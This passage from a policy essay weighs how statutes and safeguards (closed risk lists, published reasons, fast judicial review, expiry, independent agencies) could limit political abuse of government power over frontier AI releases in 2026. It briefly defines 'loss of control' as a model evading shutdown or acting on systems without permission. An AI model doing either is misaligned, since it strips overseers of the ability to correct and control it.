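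The lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring, because the government has not published its framework for reviews and a company that had changed its answers would probably keep quiet. Outsiders could partly check for such changes by asking a model the same few hundred political questions during its preview and again after broad release. A sudden shift toward the administration's positions would justify an investigation, although developers also adjust their models for other reasons. This check would miss any change a developer made before the preview.

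### Would a statute make abuse easier or harder?

Officials restricted models in 2026 without formal release authority, although opponents of such authority often compare it with a world in which the government has no power over releases. In May, thezvi argued that formal procedures that are hard to abuse could be good for the most capable models, whereas improvised decisions enable "massive corruption" and make it impossible for companies to plan. Some opponents of regulation partly agree. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Juan Londoño (2026) argued that the informal system might be worse than an "FDA for AI", a licensing agency like the one for medicines.

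A statute could still make things worse. OpenAI could legally have refused to limit GPT-5.6, even if refusing would have been unwise, but it could not legally ignore a statutory order. A statute would also outlast the current administration. Members of either party who trusted their own president not to censor models would be giving the same power to the next president from the other party.

The statute would reduce the risk of political control only if it took more power away from officials than it gave them. As Conner argues, its limits would have to apply to older laws too.

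### Which safeguards would have worked in June 2026?

The table shows how seven possible safeguards would have affected the directive on Fable 5 and the request to limit GPT-5.6. This assumes that Congress had applied each safeguard to every restriction on a model, including export controls, because otherwise none of them would have bound the Commerce Department when it restricted Fable 5.

| Safeguard | Fable 5 directive | GPT-5.6 request |
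|---|---|---|
| Closed list of risks | Little effect, because cyberattacks would be on the list | Little effect, for the same reason |
| Ban on considering viewpoint | No known effect | No known effect |
| Published reasons | Commerce would have had to explain itself | Only if the rule covered informal requests |
| Fast judicial review | A judge could have ruled while the controls were in force | No order to challenge |
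| Automatic expiry | None; Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days | None; the preview lasted 13 days |
| Congressional override | Too slow | Too slow |
| Independent agency | Commerce could not have acted alone | Only if other officials could not make requests |

A closed list would let officials restrict a model only for named dangers, such as serious cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. It is the best protection against officials blocking a release for openly political reasons, because a model's opinions on tariffs would not be on the list. But the dangers need precise definitions. Most proposals list loss of control, and an official who shared Michael's view of Claude might argue that a model that refuses an instruction is out of control. Congress could define loss of control as a model evading shutdown or acting on systems without permission, and state that refusing to answer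 does not by itself qualify.

A ban on considering viewpoint would be easy to write but hard to enforce. Officials rarely admit to a political motive, and even in Anthropic's case judges could not agree on whether there was one. The ban would also need to cover disguised judgements about viewpoint, since the "woke AI" order and the FTC both describe their aim as accuracy. The ban would still be worth including, because it would give a junior official a legal reason to refuse an improper instruction and a whistleblower a clear violation to report.

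Publishing the reasons would have made the most difference in June. If Commerce had published a summary of its security concern within two days and shown the classified evidence to a judge, outside experts could have said almost immediately whether other models had the same weakness. Officials can invent a respectable reason, but once it is published they have to defend it when a rival releases a similar model without trouble. To cover cases like GPT-5.6, the law would need to require a public log of every government request to delay a model or limit its customers, along with the criteria for choosing those customers.

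Judicial review has to be fast to matter. The California court's August decision came 177 days after Hegseth's designation and the appeals court's came after 206, whereas the Fable 5 controls lasted only 18 days. A law could require a ruling within 10 days, but speed wouldn't be enough if judges deferred to the government. In the Pentagon case, the appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it resolved unclear law in the government's favour because national security was involved. It also excused the Pentagon's failure to follow required procedures as harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). A release law should therefore put the burden of proof on the government and cancel any order for which the government skipped a required step.

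Automatic expiry would weaken an official's bargaining position in a longer episode, though it wouldn't have shortened either of these two. If an order ended after 45 days, like a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, a company with $13 billion in yearly sales at stake would know that holding out would cost at most about $1.6 billion, rather than having to guess. The limit works only if officials need new evidence to renew the order. Even then, they could hint at trouble for the company's next model.

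Congressional override would be a limited check. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a measure that goes to the president, who would usually veto one that reversed his own administration. Congress could instead make every restriction expire after 60 or 90 days unless Congress voted to extend it. A president would then need support from both chambers to keep a model off the market, though a majority that shared his politics might provide it.

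An independent agency would give the decision to commissioners with fixed terms, who might resist a president more easily than a commerce secretary could. The FTC is a discouraging example. Congress designed it as an independent commission with members from both parties, but Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025, and the commission wrote its proposal on ideological bias because an executive order had directed it to. Independence might help more in testing than in the final decision. If testers could publish results without White House approval, it would be harder for officials to claim a danger that the tests hadn't found.
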